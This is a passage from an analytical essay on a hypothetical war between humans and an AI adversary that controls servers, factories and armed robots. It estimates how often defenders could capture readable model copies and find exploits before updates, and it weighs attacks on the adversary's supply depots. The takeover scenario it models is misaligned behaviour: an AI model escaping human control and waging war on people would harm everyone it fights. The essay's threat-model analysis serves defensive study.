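On these assumptions, the weakness of individual copies barely helps the human side. The defenders' best measures are crude, such as finding the servers, disconnecting them and restoring damaged systems from backups, none of which requires a captured copy. This could change if the adversary needed one particular data centre, or if the defenders had obtained the adversary's weights before the campaign began.

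### Three years of field robots

Now suppose the adversary controls factories and territory, and fights for three years with ground robots and drones that carry their own models. It loses 200 machines a day, and one in 50 falls into human hands intact. That is four a day, or 1,460 a year. If the protection fails on 1% of these captured machines, people get about 15 readable copies a year, or about one every 25 days.

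Assume also that they need two days to find a working trick, and that each update makes older copies useless. If *U* is the number of days between updates, *S* the days of searching and *M* the average number of days between readable copies, which arrive at random, the share of the war in which people have a working trick is

*1 − S/U − (M/U) × (1 − e^(−(U − S)/M))*

With weekly updates, that is 7% of the time; with monthly updates, 37%; and with updates every 90 days, 71%. Old flaws that survive retraining, as KataGo's did, would raise these figures. Better protection or a smaller model on each robot would lower them, or make each success less useful.

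The calculation covers only tricks that need no new equipment, such as a sentence, a paint pattern or a false radio message. Countermeasures that need new hardware take far longer, and Ukraine's experience suggests that the enemy can modify its machines again before a countermeasure is ready. If the robots' main weakness were in their radios, people might spend the war building countermeasures to radios the adversary had already changed. The adversary's own hardware changes are also slow, since it can retrain a model in days but can't rebuild 20,000 robots that quickly.

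Over three years, the outcome would depend heavily on which side can do more research. An AI adversary might have a much greater advantage of scale than Russia has over Ukraine, since it could run as many copies of its best engineer as its computers allow. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars with AI to drag on with ambiguous results. A long war would give people more captures to learn from, but it would also give the adversary more time to improve its models and set its opponents against one another.

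An AI adversary that uses robots has to expose more than copies of its model. Robots need parts, fuel or electricity, and somewhere to be repaired, and people can attack factories and depots without knowing anything about the model. If they destroy enough of these sites, the adversary can't treat its units as expendable, because the machines it loses are harder to replace and also expose its weights.
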